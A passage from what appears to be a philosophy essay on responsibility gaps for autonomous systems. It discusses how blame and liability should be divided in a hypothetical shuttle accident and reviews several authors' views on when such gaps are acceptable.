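Another possibility is to decide in advance who will bear any remaining burden, based on how much control each party had beforehand and how much it expected to benefit. This would place most of the burden on the company, which controlled the flow of information and stood to earn money from the evening service, and very little on the supervisor. It is a good way to divide costs, because those who gain from a risk help to pay for it. But while expecting to benefit can justify a larger share of liability,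 it cannot justify more blame, which requires control together with understanding. A shareholder who knew nothing about the shuttles and had no influence over them might gain more from the evening service than the manager did, but would deserve no blame for the accident. Looking at who had control earlier, however, may reveal blame that was there all along, for instance for the false assurance to the supervisor.

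### Leaving some gaps open

Da Silva summarises John Danaher as arguing that people facing a tragic choice can pretend it is not tragic, accept responsibility for it themselves, or delegate it to a machine. Delegation can spare people psychological strain, shift burdens to those better able to bear them and make it easier to do what has to be done. Da Silva gives the example of a hospital that can treat only one of two patients and follows the recommendation of a reasonable AI system. Nobody is fully responsible for the other patient going without care, and nobody in the example assigns further blame or substitutes anything for it.

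Other philosophers accept gaps for more ordinary reasons. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we do not insist on finding a culprit. They would accept machines on similar terms if the risk to each person is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume we already know which precautions are reasonable. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but the standard of care for AI is in dispute.

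Neither argument excuses the shuttle company. Its choice was not tragic, because it could have delayed the evening service until the engineer approved it. It could also have lowered the risk by running the shuttle only in daylight or on well-lit streets. A gap would be easier to tolerate if the company had shared the engineer's figures and limited the shuttle to conditions in which it worked well, and the shuttle had still injured a cyclist because of a fault that nobody could reasonably have found.
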